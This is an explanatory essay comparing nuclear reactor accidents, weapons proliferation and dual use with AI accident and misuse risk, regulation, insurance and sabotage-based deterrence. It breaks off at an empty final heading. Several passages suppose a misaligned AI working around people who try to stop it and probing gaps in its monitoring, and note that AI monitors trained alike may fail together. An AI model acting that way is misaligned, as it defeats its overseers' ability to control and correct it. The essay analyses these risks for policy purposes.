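# Nuclear Power and Advanced AI Compared: Accidents, Weapons and Dual Civilian and Military Use

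## The two dangers of nuclear technology and their counterparts in AI

Nuclear technology uses the energy released when atomic nuclei split, a process called fission. Power stations use fission to make electricity, and armed forces use it in bombs. Both uses go back to one experiment in Chicago on 2 December 1942, when the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team ran the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction. Work on weapons and power then took separate paths, though the same physics links them, according to the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023).

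Nuclear technology carries two dangers. One is accident risk, the risk of serious harm that nobody intended, as when a reactor overheats and releases radioactive material. The other is weapons risk, the risk that a state or group acquires the technology to coerce or harm others, and then does so. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, so a power programme can bring a country closer to building a bomb.

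People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on nuclear history. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, cited the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating technology. Hundreds of experts have also signed a statement that ranks controlling AI alongside preventing nuclear war. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts both episodes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* and warns against simple analogies. One problem with such analogies is that "nuclear" can mean reactors or bombs, which call for different remedies.

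### How a reactor works and how it melts down

Most power reactors run on uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. This reaction grows at every step in a bomb, but in a reactor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101*, control rods keep it steady, so that on average only one neutron from each fission causes another fission.

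Ordinary water-cooled reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, so fuel makers enrich the uranium, raising that share to between 3 and 5 per cent. The fuel then goes into thousands of sealed metal tubes. According to *What is a Chain Reaction?*, an explainer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a typical reactor holds about 60 tons of uranium, including about three tons of uranium-235. Heat from fission makes steam, which drives a generator.

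Operators can stop the chain reaction in moments, but the reactor goes on producing some heat because fission leaves behind unstable atoms that keep decaying. Touran (2011) puts this "decay heat" at 6 to 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and below 1 per cent within a day. In a large plant, 1 per cent of full power is 30 million watts, which water has to carry away.

If cooling water stops reaching a reactor's core, the core melts. *Reactor Core Damage* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes how this happens. The water level drops until the top of the core is exposed. Rising steam cools the exposed fuel for a while, but eventually can't remove enough heat. At roughly 800 to 1,000°C, the metal tubes holding the fuel react with the steam, which adds more heat and releases large amounts of hydrogen. The tubes swell and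 burst. Then the metal melts, followed by the ceramic fuel, and the molten mass slumps to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel. By this point, two of the barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world, the fuel pellets and their tubes, have been destroyed. The debris may burn through the vessel, and the hydrogen may explode and breach the containment building, the last barrier.

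At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in 1979, the sequence stopped partway. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape while the control-room instruments showed it closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the core partially melted, but the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in 2011, the sequence went further, although the first line of defence worked. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, all three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and switchboards. Unit 1 lost all means of cooling. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) estimates that it was producing 92 megawatts of decay heat at the moment of shutdown.

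### Why a reactor cannot explode like a bomb

Reactors can explode, as Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did in April 1986. During a test, its power surged to perhaps 100 times the normal level, and the water boiled so fast that it blew the reactor apart. The American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl Remembered* classes this as a steam explosion rather than a nuclear one.

A commercial power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, for two reasons. First, its fuel contains no more than about 5 per cent uranium-235, far too little for a nuclear explosive, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body. Second, nothing in the reactor drives nuclear material together as fast as a bomb requires. Meneley (2000), in *A Reactor Cannot Explode Like a Nuclear Bomb*, explains that bomb material starts to heat up as soon as its parts come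 together. If they come together slowly, they melt and fall apart, which ends the reaction. A bomb therefore needs a chemical explosive to drive the parts into place, where they stay for the few millionths of a second in which all the energy comes out.

The worst accident Meneley can construct for his own type of reactor is molten fuel dropping into water. This can cause an explosion, but a weak one for the heat involved. Molten aluminium in water typically produces a shock of 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, compared with 100,000 or more for a solid chemical explosive. Meneley also estimates that both shutdown systems would fail together less than once in a million pipe breaks. He worked for Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which designs reactors, so this estimate is not independent, but the argument about assembly does not depend on it. Reactor accidents are still dangerous, mainly because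 of the radioactive material that escapes and much less because of the blast. The explosion and fire at Chernobyl spread massive amounts of this material.

### Two routes to a bomb

A bomb needs fissile material, uranium-235 or plutonium, in concentrated form. Neither route to it leads straight out of a power reactor.

The uranium route to a weapon branches off at the enrichment plant, before the fuel reaches the reactor. Weapons designers want uranium with about 90 per cent uranium-235, and a state that can enrich to 5 per cent has already done more than two-thirds of the work. Sources differ on the enrichment level at which the danger begins. Some new reactor designs call for fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which the Office of Nuclear Energy describes as well below weapons grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* cites independent analysis suggesting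 that such fuel could be used directly in a weapon, though in larger quantities. These claims can both be right, because uranium below weapons grade may still be usable in a weapon. If usability is the threshold that matters, a future reactor could run on bomb material, and the branching point would move.

The plutonium route to a bomb branches off after the reactor. Every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium-239, because uranium-238 that captures a neutron decays into it in two steps. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until somebody separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. NTI rates this as easier than enrichment and notes that the US government published the method in the 1950s. Ten countries are known to be able to reprocess spent fuel, and as of 2023 Japan was the only one without nuclear weapons that did so. Light-water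 reactors, which make up four-fifths of the world's power reactors, yield plutonium of poor quality for weapons. A first-time bomb maker might well avoid it, although plutonium of any quality can work.

A country can therefore run reactors for decades, buy its fuel abroad, store the spent fuel untouched, and have neither route to a bomb. But Röhrlich argues from the historical record that the thresholds in force between civilian and military use came out of political and legal bargaining as well as technical work, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on opposing views of where the line lay.

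### Safety and safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In exchange, they receive access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and carries out the inspections. In checks called safeguards, its inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find, using seals and surveillance cameras. When a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, the board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

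A national safety regulator, such as the NRC in the United States, sets and enforces rules for plant design and operator training. Since the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC has stationed at least two resident inspectors at every American plant.

Safety and safeguards are separate tasks with separate rules. A foreword by the IAEA's safety advisers lists both, along with security, the protection of plants and material against theft and sabotage. Safety inspectors check whether valves will close and operators can trust their gauges, while safeguards inspectors check whether any material has gone missing. A plant can meet one set of rules and fail the other, because a well-run reactor can supply material for a weapons programme, and a reactor can melt down even if its owners can account for all its fuel.

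### The AI side

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training tasks. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips.

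Many writers on AI policy treat those chips as the counterpart of uranium. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports one limit of this comparison: nothing in the nuclear field directly corresponds to a developer's ability to release trained weights for anyone to copy.

Training can also lead to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not want. The system works out its own strategies for meeting an objective. That objective may poorly describe what people wanted, or the system may learn it wrongly, according to an article on the trade site HSToday.

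By 2019, people commonly divided the risks from AI into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the standard meanings. Accident risk covers harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk covers people using AI unethically, and above all maliciously, such as making fake videos to disrupt politics. These two categories partly correspond to the two nuclear dangers.

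| Nuclear danger | AI counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident: cooling fails, fuel melts, radioactive material escapes | Accident risk: a system does serious harm that nobody intended, for instance through misalignment | Molten fuel has no aims. A misaligned system pursues a goal, and might work around the people who try to stop it. |
| Nuclear weapons: a state or group obtains a bomb and threatens or strikes with it | Misuse risk: people use a system to do harm | Misuse also takes in petty fraud, far below weapons risk. A bomb maker must enrich or reprocess; someone with a copy of the weights may need no such step. |

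Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that accidents and misuse do not cover all the risks. Both categories focus on the last link in a chain of causes, the careless engineer or the malicious user, and so direct policy towards that person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which arises from the way a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. If AI made it much easier to track another country's missiles and submarines, for example, each side in a crisis might feel pressure to strike before it lost its weapons, even though no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one.

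Structural pressures, such as competition between companies, can also cause events that look like plain accidents. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

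"Accident" is an awkward word for cases like this one. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage fits the nuclear record better, since everyone would call Three Mile Island an accident, and the NRC attributes it partly to design faults and human error. In this usage, accident risk includes harm caused by negligence, as long as nobody intended the harm.

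The works that Hatz reviews tend to divide according to the two dangers. Writers on domestic safety rules draw on the NRC and aviation, while writers on international security draw on deterrence and the control of materials. There are four competing views on which comparison should guide policy. Some writers think the main danger from AI is a reactor-style accident, and others think it is weapons-style spread and use. A third group thinks civilian and military use are too entangled to govern separately and wants joint control of both, while sceptics think the nuclear comparison is misleading altogether. The four groups disagree on five questions: whether reactor accidents or nuclear weapons do more harm, whether civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons, whether an outsider can tell civilian use from military use, whether AI has any input as controllable as fissile material, and whether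 accidents and attacks are separate problems.

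## The view that AI's main danger is a reactor-style accident

Some AI safety researchers expect the worst harm from advanced AI to come from misalignment, in systems whose makers meant no harm. They think a failing reactor is a better model of the danger than a bomb. *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion on a forum for these researchers, contains a short statement of the case and several replies. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, very probably wrote the opening comment. In an interview on 6 August 2019, transcribed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he said he had recently posted a comment about comparisons between AI and nuclear war, and he repeated one of the thread's main points.

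### The 2019 argument and the replies

The opening comment deals only with misalignment, not military uses of AI. Misalignment researchers are trying to prevent accidents, whereas states build nuclear weapons to use them or threaten to. Everyone can agree that nuclear accidents are bad, so everyone should be able to agree that AI accidents are too. The usual objection is that developers will sacrifice safety for capability, but the commenter asks whether that happened with nuclear technology. The commenter also sees no AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Chernobyl may therefore be a better comparison than the arms race.

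In the interview, Shah explained why this should make coordination easier. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side, but a misaligned system that caused a catastrophe would also hurt the country that built it. He doubted rivals would race ahead with no thought for safety, because extinction is worse than coming second. He also doubted the race would have a clear end point, since he expected AI systems to improve gradually. But he said he would worry a bit if the United States and China came to believe that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, would win everything.

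One commenter replied that people mostly use the nuclear comparison to predict a race, and that the prediction holds whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. States built the bomb despite its dangers because they wanted military power and protection against anyone else who had it, and AI offers similar advantages. Another commenter said that most people would prefer their own side to succeed, but would rather see the other side succeed than have anybody build a misaligned system. If a small reduction in safety makes development much faster, each side has a reason to take slightly more risk than its rival, and then slightly more again.

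A further reply gave an extreme example. Suppose one side's project has a 99 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and its rival's, slightly ahead, has a 98 per cent chance. If the first side drops out, the rival can slow down and cut its risk to 1 per cent. Let A be the value to the first side of a catastrophe, B the value of the rival succeeding safely, and C the value of succeeding safely itself. Dropping out is then worth 0.99B + 0.01A, while staying in and finishing first is worth 0.01C + 0.99A. If A is 0 and C is 100, dropping out is better as long as B is more than about 1. The commenter who had described the race accepted this, but pointed out that each side would still want the other to drop out. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the risks and agree on them. If one side thinks its own risk is 2 per cent, it has much less reason to stop.

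The opening commenter was more sympathetic to the prediction of a future race, but thought AI differed from the early nuclear age. AI researchers published openly and disliked working with governments and the military, governments showed little interest in AGI, and OpenAI and DeepMind were not enemies. The commenter predicted, with low confidence, that these conditions would last, except perhaps the openness. The reply was that governments would get involved once AGI seemed close. That reply has held up better, since by 2025 Hatz could review a body of research on rivalry between the United States and China and cite a proposal for a government-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project.

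Perhaps the most damaging objection to this view is that people who agree that accidents are bad can still disagree about how much to give up to prevent them. In the 1960s the United States kept bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, accepting a risk of accidents in exchange for readiness. One crashed in Greenland in 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Civilian risks raise the same problem. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, with the first formal frameworks for weighing such risks. Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones that others impose on them. People living near a reactor and the company that owns it can therefore look at the same accident figures and want different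 rules.

Another commenter agreed that nuclear power was a better comparison than nuclear weapons, but thought the link between the two also mattered. A state that wants a bomb will claim to want only power stations, and it is hard to tell which states are sincere. The opening argument leaves out military uses, so it can show at most that misalignment resembles a reactor accident, not that it is the main danger.

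### What reactor regulators require

If AI's main danger is an accident, reactor regulation offers existing tools, the most basic of which is licensing. In the United States, a company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to run it, though since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. The company has to file a detailed safety analysis and satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it loads any fuel. The NRC can refuse without proving that the plant is dangerous.

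The design has to provide defence in depth, with several layers of protection, each there in case the one before it fails. The IAEA describes five levels. Good construction prevents faults, and control systems catch those that still occur. Emergency systems deal with accidents the designers foresaw. Further measures limit the damage if the core starts to melt, and evacuation plans protect people if radioactive material escapes.

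Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely all the layers are to fail together. The method entered reactor regulation with the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. Analysts start with a fault, such as the loss of grid power in a storm. They draw an event tree, which splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. They multiply the fault's frequency by the probabilities along each path to get the frequency of that sequence of events. They then add up the paths that end in a damaged core to get how often that fault is expected to lead to core damage.

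Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators and a cooling pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, with batteries to power the pump's controls. The probabilities here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Event | Probability | Resulting frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.05 a year | Once in 20 years |
| Both generators fail | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | Once in 8,000 years |
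| The steam-driven pump also fails, and the core is damaged | 0.1 | Once in 80,000 years |
| The pump works, but the batteries run out before power returns, and the core is damaged | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Once in about 44,000 years |
| Core damage by either route | 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 | Once in about 29,000 years |

This result depends on the two generators failing independently. If one grid failure in 50 comes with a flood that knocks out both, the chance of losing both generators rises from 0.25 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. Core damage would then occur once in about 3,200 years on average, nine times as often as before. This is called a common-cause failure, and the tsunami at Fukushima caused one.

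Regulators compare such results with targets. Under the NRC's safety goals of 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying from cancer that people nearby already face from other causes. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes similar limits for AI, misreports this as a less than 0.1 per cent chance that the reactor raises cancer risks at all. The NRC also uses a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. About 400 reactors operate worldwide, so if they all just met the benchmark, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average.

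### Learning from accidents and paying for them

Three Mile Island might not have happened if its operators had been told about an earlier incident. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. American plants now have to report significant events to the NRC, and other operators can learn from the reports.

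In 1979 American utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their own plants. Its inspection teams include staff from other plants and look for bad practice. Joseph Rees called his history of this system *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a reason to care how its competitors ran their reactors. AI companies would have the same reason to care about each other's safety if they expected one developer's accident to bring restrictions on everyone.

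Liability law gives operators a financial reason to be careful. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but utilities largely stayed out because they couldn't get affordable insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 partly to this problem. The Act made insurance compulsory and directed claims to the operator. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it also imposed strict liability, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

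*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. All reactor owners then share losses up to about $13 billion, even when the accident happens at somebody else's plant. The government is responsible for losses above that, although the Act leaves Congress to decide how to pay them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers make a serious effort to price the risk at each reactor site, and that the business has been profitable. The government has also made a modest profit from the system, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But this is weak evidence that anyone has priced the largest accidents correctly. If catastrophes are rare, we would expect decades of profit even if they were mispriced. Insurers' losses also stop at the policy limit, and no American accident has come close to using up the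 industry's layer of coverage.

### Proposals for AI

*When Code Isn't Law*, by Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell (2025), argues that governments should keep using expert agencies, which have worked for nuclear power and aviation, but adapt them to AI. Engineers cannot check an AI model against a specification as they can a reactor, because the model's behaviour emerges from training. The paper therefore calls for a regulator with the power to license developers, demand information about training data and models, and intervene quickly when something goes wrong. In the longer term, it calls for research into kinds of AI that can be mathematically proven safe.

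Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, would put the burden of proof on developers. A regulator would set limits for certain risks, and developers of high-risk systems would have to show that they keep those risks below the limits. They would do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to develop or run. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour in tests, its internal workings and how it was trained. They would also consider the developer's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

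*Taking control* would apply this rule to all AI development that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, banning the work until the developer had shown it was safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends something similar for a single project to build AGI. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before passing each in a series of preset thresholds. The board would also set numerical limits on risk, as the NRC does for core damage, and could set a stricter limit for irreversible loss of control than for other dangers.

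In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Checks would then come earlier than under a rule that covered only the release of finished models. The timing matters if a system could do harm during training, much as a reactor becomes dangerous when it first starts up, before it sells any electricity.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the liability model to frontier AI. Developers of frontier models would bear strict but limited liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable. Developers would also have to carry insurance, because otherwise a company could take risks far greater than its assets and go bankrupt if they went wrong.

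Compulsory insurance could also help people understand the risks. Trout expects insurers to model them, monitor developers, advise on preventing losses and lobby for stricter rules, as they have done in nuclear power. He also worries about the winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates an unknown risk offers the lowest price and wins the business. American nuclear insurers avoid this by working as a pool instead of competing for each plant.

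*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the government cover the largest AI losses too, arguing that promising this in advance lets the government ask for something in return. Insurers could also set prices using government tests of whether a model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, since private evaluators could not produce that information themselves.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how severe it was. A melted core is easy to recognise, but if an AI system gives thousands of companies slightly bad advice, it may be hard to say when the accident happened, or whether there was one. A larger problem is that nobody could collect on a policy after human extinction. Trout partly addresses this by including near misses, so that a developer would face claims before such a catastrophe,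 but this helps only if there is some warning beforehand.

### What could replace physics and failure rates

An event tree for an AI system is easy to draw, but its probabilities are hard to estimate. One might multiply the chance that training produces a misaligned model by the chance that tests miss it, and then by the chance that monitoring fails to stop it. Reactor analysts have records of how often pumps and generators fail, and they can calculate from physics how long a core can go without cooling. Even so, a 1978 review for the NRC, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, found that the *Reactor Safety Study* had greatly understated its uncertainty.

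In a story from the 2019 thread, the mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Los Alamos during the war, recalled a colleague asking him to check a calculation of the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found no mistake in the arithmetic, but he could not vouch for the formulas, because no experiment could reach the energies involved. An AI developer would be in much the same position if it calculated the chance of losing control of a system more capable than any before it.

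Common-cause failure is also harder to rule out. If a company uses one AI model to monitor another and trains both on similar data, both may fail in the same situations. Multiplying their failure rates will then make the pair look much safer than it is. A misaligned system might also look for gaps in its monitoring.

Shah answers that experience will supply much of what is missing. He expects AI systems to improve gradually and fail in smaller ways before they can fail catastrophically, so developers will notice and fix each kind of problem while it is survivable. He cites research on fairness, which grew quickly after people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Partly for this reason, he gave a very rough 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term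 future.

Other participants in the thread doubted that small failures would reveal the large ones. One expected new kinds of problem to appear around the time a system became able to understand its own training, and so trusted mathematical analysis more than trial and error. Another participant, who shared Shah's view, suggested that the real disagreement was whether developers would fix the underlying cause or only the symptom. Davis-Besse supports the doubters, because almost the same sequence of events occurred there 18 months before Three Mile Island and the industry still failed to act on the warning. Shah's optimism also depends on gradual progress. He said that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of disaster at perhaps 70 per cent or more, though he had little confidence in that number.

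*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a more modest approach. It accepts that limits on risk are more principled but finds them hard to evaluate reliably, so it recommends that companies use risk limits to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. This is workable now, but it gives up much of what made the nuclear method attractive. A test can show that a model can write malicious software, for example, but not how often it would do so unprompted. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* goes further, arguing that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without the agreed, verifiable limits that gave it meaning in nuclear power.

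Some proponents accept that the numbers are missing and see this as a reason for regulation. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe, and concludes that developers should not build one until they do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also wants strict adherence to safety cases, but admits that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before it is trained. A regulator who enforced the standard literally could never permit the training that might show whether such a model was safe. Reactor licensing never had this problem to the same degree, because engineers could test fuel, pumps and valves separately and run small research reactors before building large ones. A strict safety-case rule for frontier AI could therefore amount to a ban of unknown length, and even governments that agree about the danger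 of accidents may refuse to accept one.

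## The view that AI's main danger is weapons-style spread and use

A government that halted advanced AI until someone proved it safe would have to trust its rivals to halt too. Some strategists who start from this problem accept that AI systems can fail, but think it matters more who holds the most capable systems and how they use them. They therefore compare AI to nuclear weapons and look for remedies in deterrence and nonproliferation.

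### The argument from strategic advantage

This view starts from what a state could do with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. If one of those weapons were a missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear attack, the country could strike others without fear of retaliation. It would also gain an economic advantage, because tireless AI workers would let it turn money directly into labour. The American Bazaar reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks people to imagine one country controlling "100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner".

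A lead of a few months would not normally give a country that much power. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could pull decisively ahead, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could widen suddenly in an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month. At that pace, a rival six months behind would be 60 years of research behind. But if shortages of chips or electricity slowed the research, the gap might stay small, and advanced AI would be one more valuable technology in which two large powers are roughly level.

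Few countries can compete in building frontier AI models, because the hardware costs billions of dollars. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. If chips can be controlled, a handful of governments could therefore try to decide who else can build these models.

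Strategists also assume that some of those left out would use advanced AI to do harm. States can't rely on each other's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured if America said its superintelligence was peaceful. Smaller groups might use AI to make biological weapons. O'Keefe described a test by the research organisation RAND in which people planned a simulated attack with help from language models. The models' answers were wrong, inconsistent or easy to find online. He thought it reasonable to worry that better models might make up for attackers' lack of practical know-how by helping them fix problems as they worked. The models in that test are now more than two years old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

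Finally, there may not be much time. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, told the US government in 2025 that the country had "a narrow window" to secure critical technologies. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and once it succeeds, export controls will become much less effective. Stolen model weights would be harder to recover than a warhead, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file.

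### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, turns this case into a three-part policy for the United States. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the country. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hatz lists the proposed methods as securing chips and model weights and building technical safeguards against misuse. Deterrence is aimed at rival powers that can build advanced AI themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

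Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company is about to start an intelligence recursion. If the project succeeds, China may never be able to defend itself again, and no American promise can remove that fear. China also has the means to interfere. The largest data centres are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat, most AI companies guard their networks poorly, and chips come through a few vulnerable suppliers. China might begin with a covert cyberattack to spoil a training run and, if that failed, escalate as far as missile strikes. The American government can foresee this, so it expects the project to fail and has a reason to stop the company from starting it. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

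Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to sabotage an AI project before it is finished. Sabotage can therefore deter even if the victim never learns who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also has the more modest aim of delaying the most dangerous projects for some years, until states have better ways to check on each other.

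Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation will arise by itself but that states will need to maintain it. They recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and open them to some form of inspection. They also advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

The three parts are hard to reconcile. To be competitive, the United States has to stay ahead, but under deterrence, getting too far ahead gives China a reason to attack. Nonproliferation requires AI companies to keep thieves out, while deterrence works better if foreign saboteurs can get in. A company could in principle protect its weights and leave its cooling equipment exposed, but much of the security that stops thieves would also stop saboteurs.

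### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state is about as badly off if it stops its AI programme as if a rival sabotages it, since it loses the programme either way.

Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 100 to a state and that sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of preventing it. Trying for dominance is then worth 10 on average. If the only alternative is to give up advanced AI, which is worth 0, the state should try.

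Hendrycks and Khoja want to make holding back more attractive by aiming the threats at especially risky methods, above all recursion, so that a state that held back could keep the rest of its AI industry. If that industry is worth 20, holding back becomes the better choice. They would also make trying less attractive, because a state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give others grounds for stronger measures. The first reply is more convincing, because the second depends on a threat of wider conflict, which is what the critics fear.

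### Seeing a rival's project

A state can only deter AI development that it can detect. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks the United States and China would often misread each other. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leave nothing to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built for much less money than comparable American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

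Arnold also points out that American intelligence would have to watch many laboratories and work sites, and Chinese intelligence would have to watch at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States. A breakthrough might come too quickly for either to react. A spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal some of its methods, so spying could speed up the race.

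If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack for no reason. It might also miss a real project and never get another chance to stop it. Each side knows that the other is also deciding whether to attack, and may strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose inspections and regular talks to reduce the dangers. They are right that two frightened governments with poor information could go to war by mistake without any doctrine encouraging them. But they also want states to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which would make it easier for a government to act on a false alarm.

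### Agreeing on a red line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney think this helps make MAD work, and that MAIM has no equivalent. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that deterrence needs some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect early enough to intervene and prevent smarter-than-human systems. He worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

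Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion itself as the red line and say that most projections place it months or years before superintelligence. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they have never said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that some red lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to use.

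The cyberattack example supports the argument less than it seems to. If an attack brought down the American power grid, everyone would know, even if they disagreed about who was responsible. But a company can automate its research gradually, with people checking less of the work each month, without outsiders seeing any change. An intelligence service would have to tell whether AI was doing all of the research or almost all of it. Without inspectors or a source inside the company, it would probably be guessing.

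### The risk of escalation

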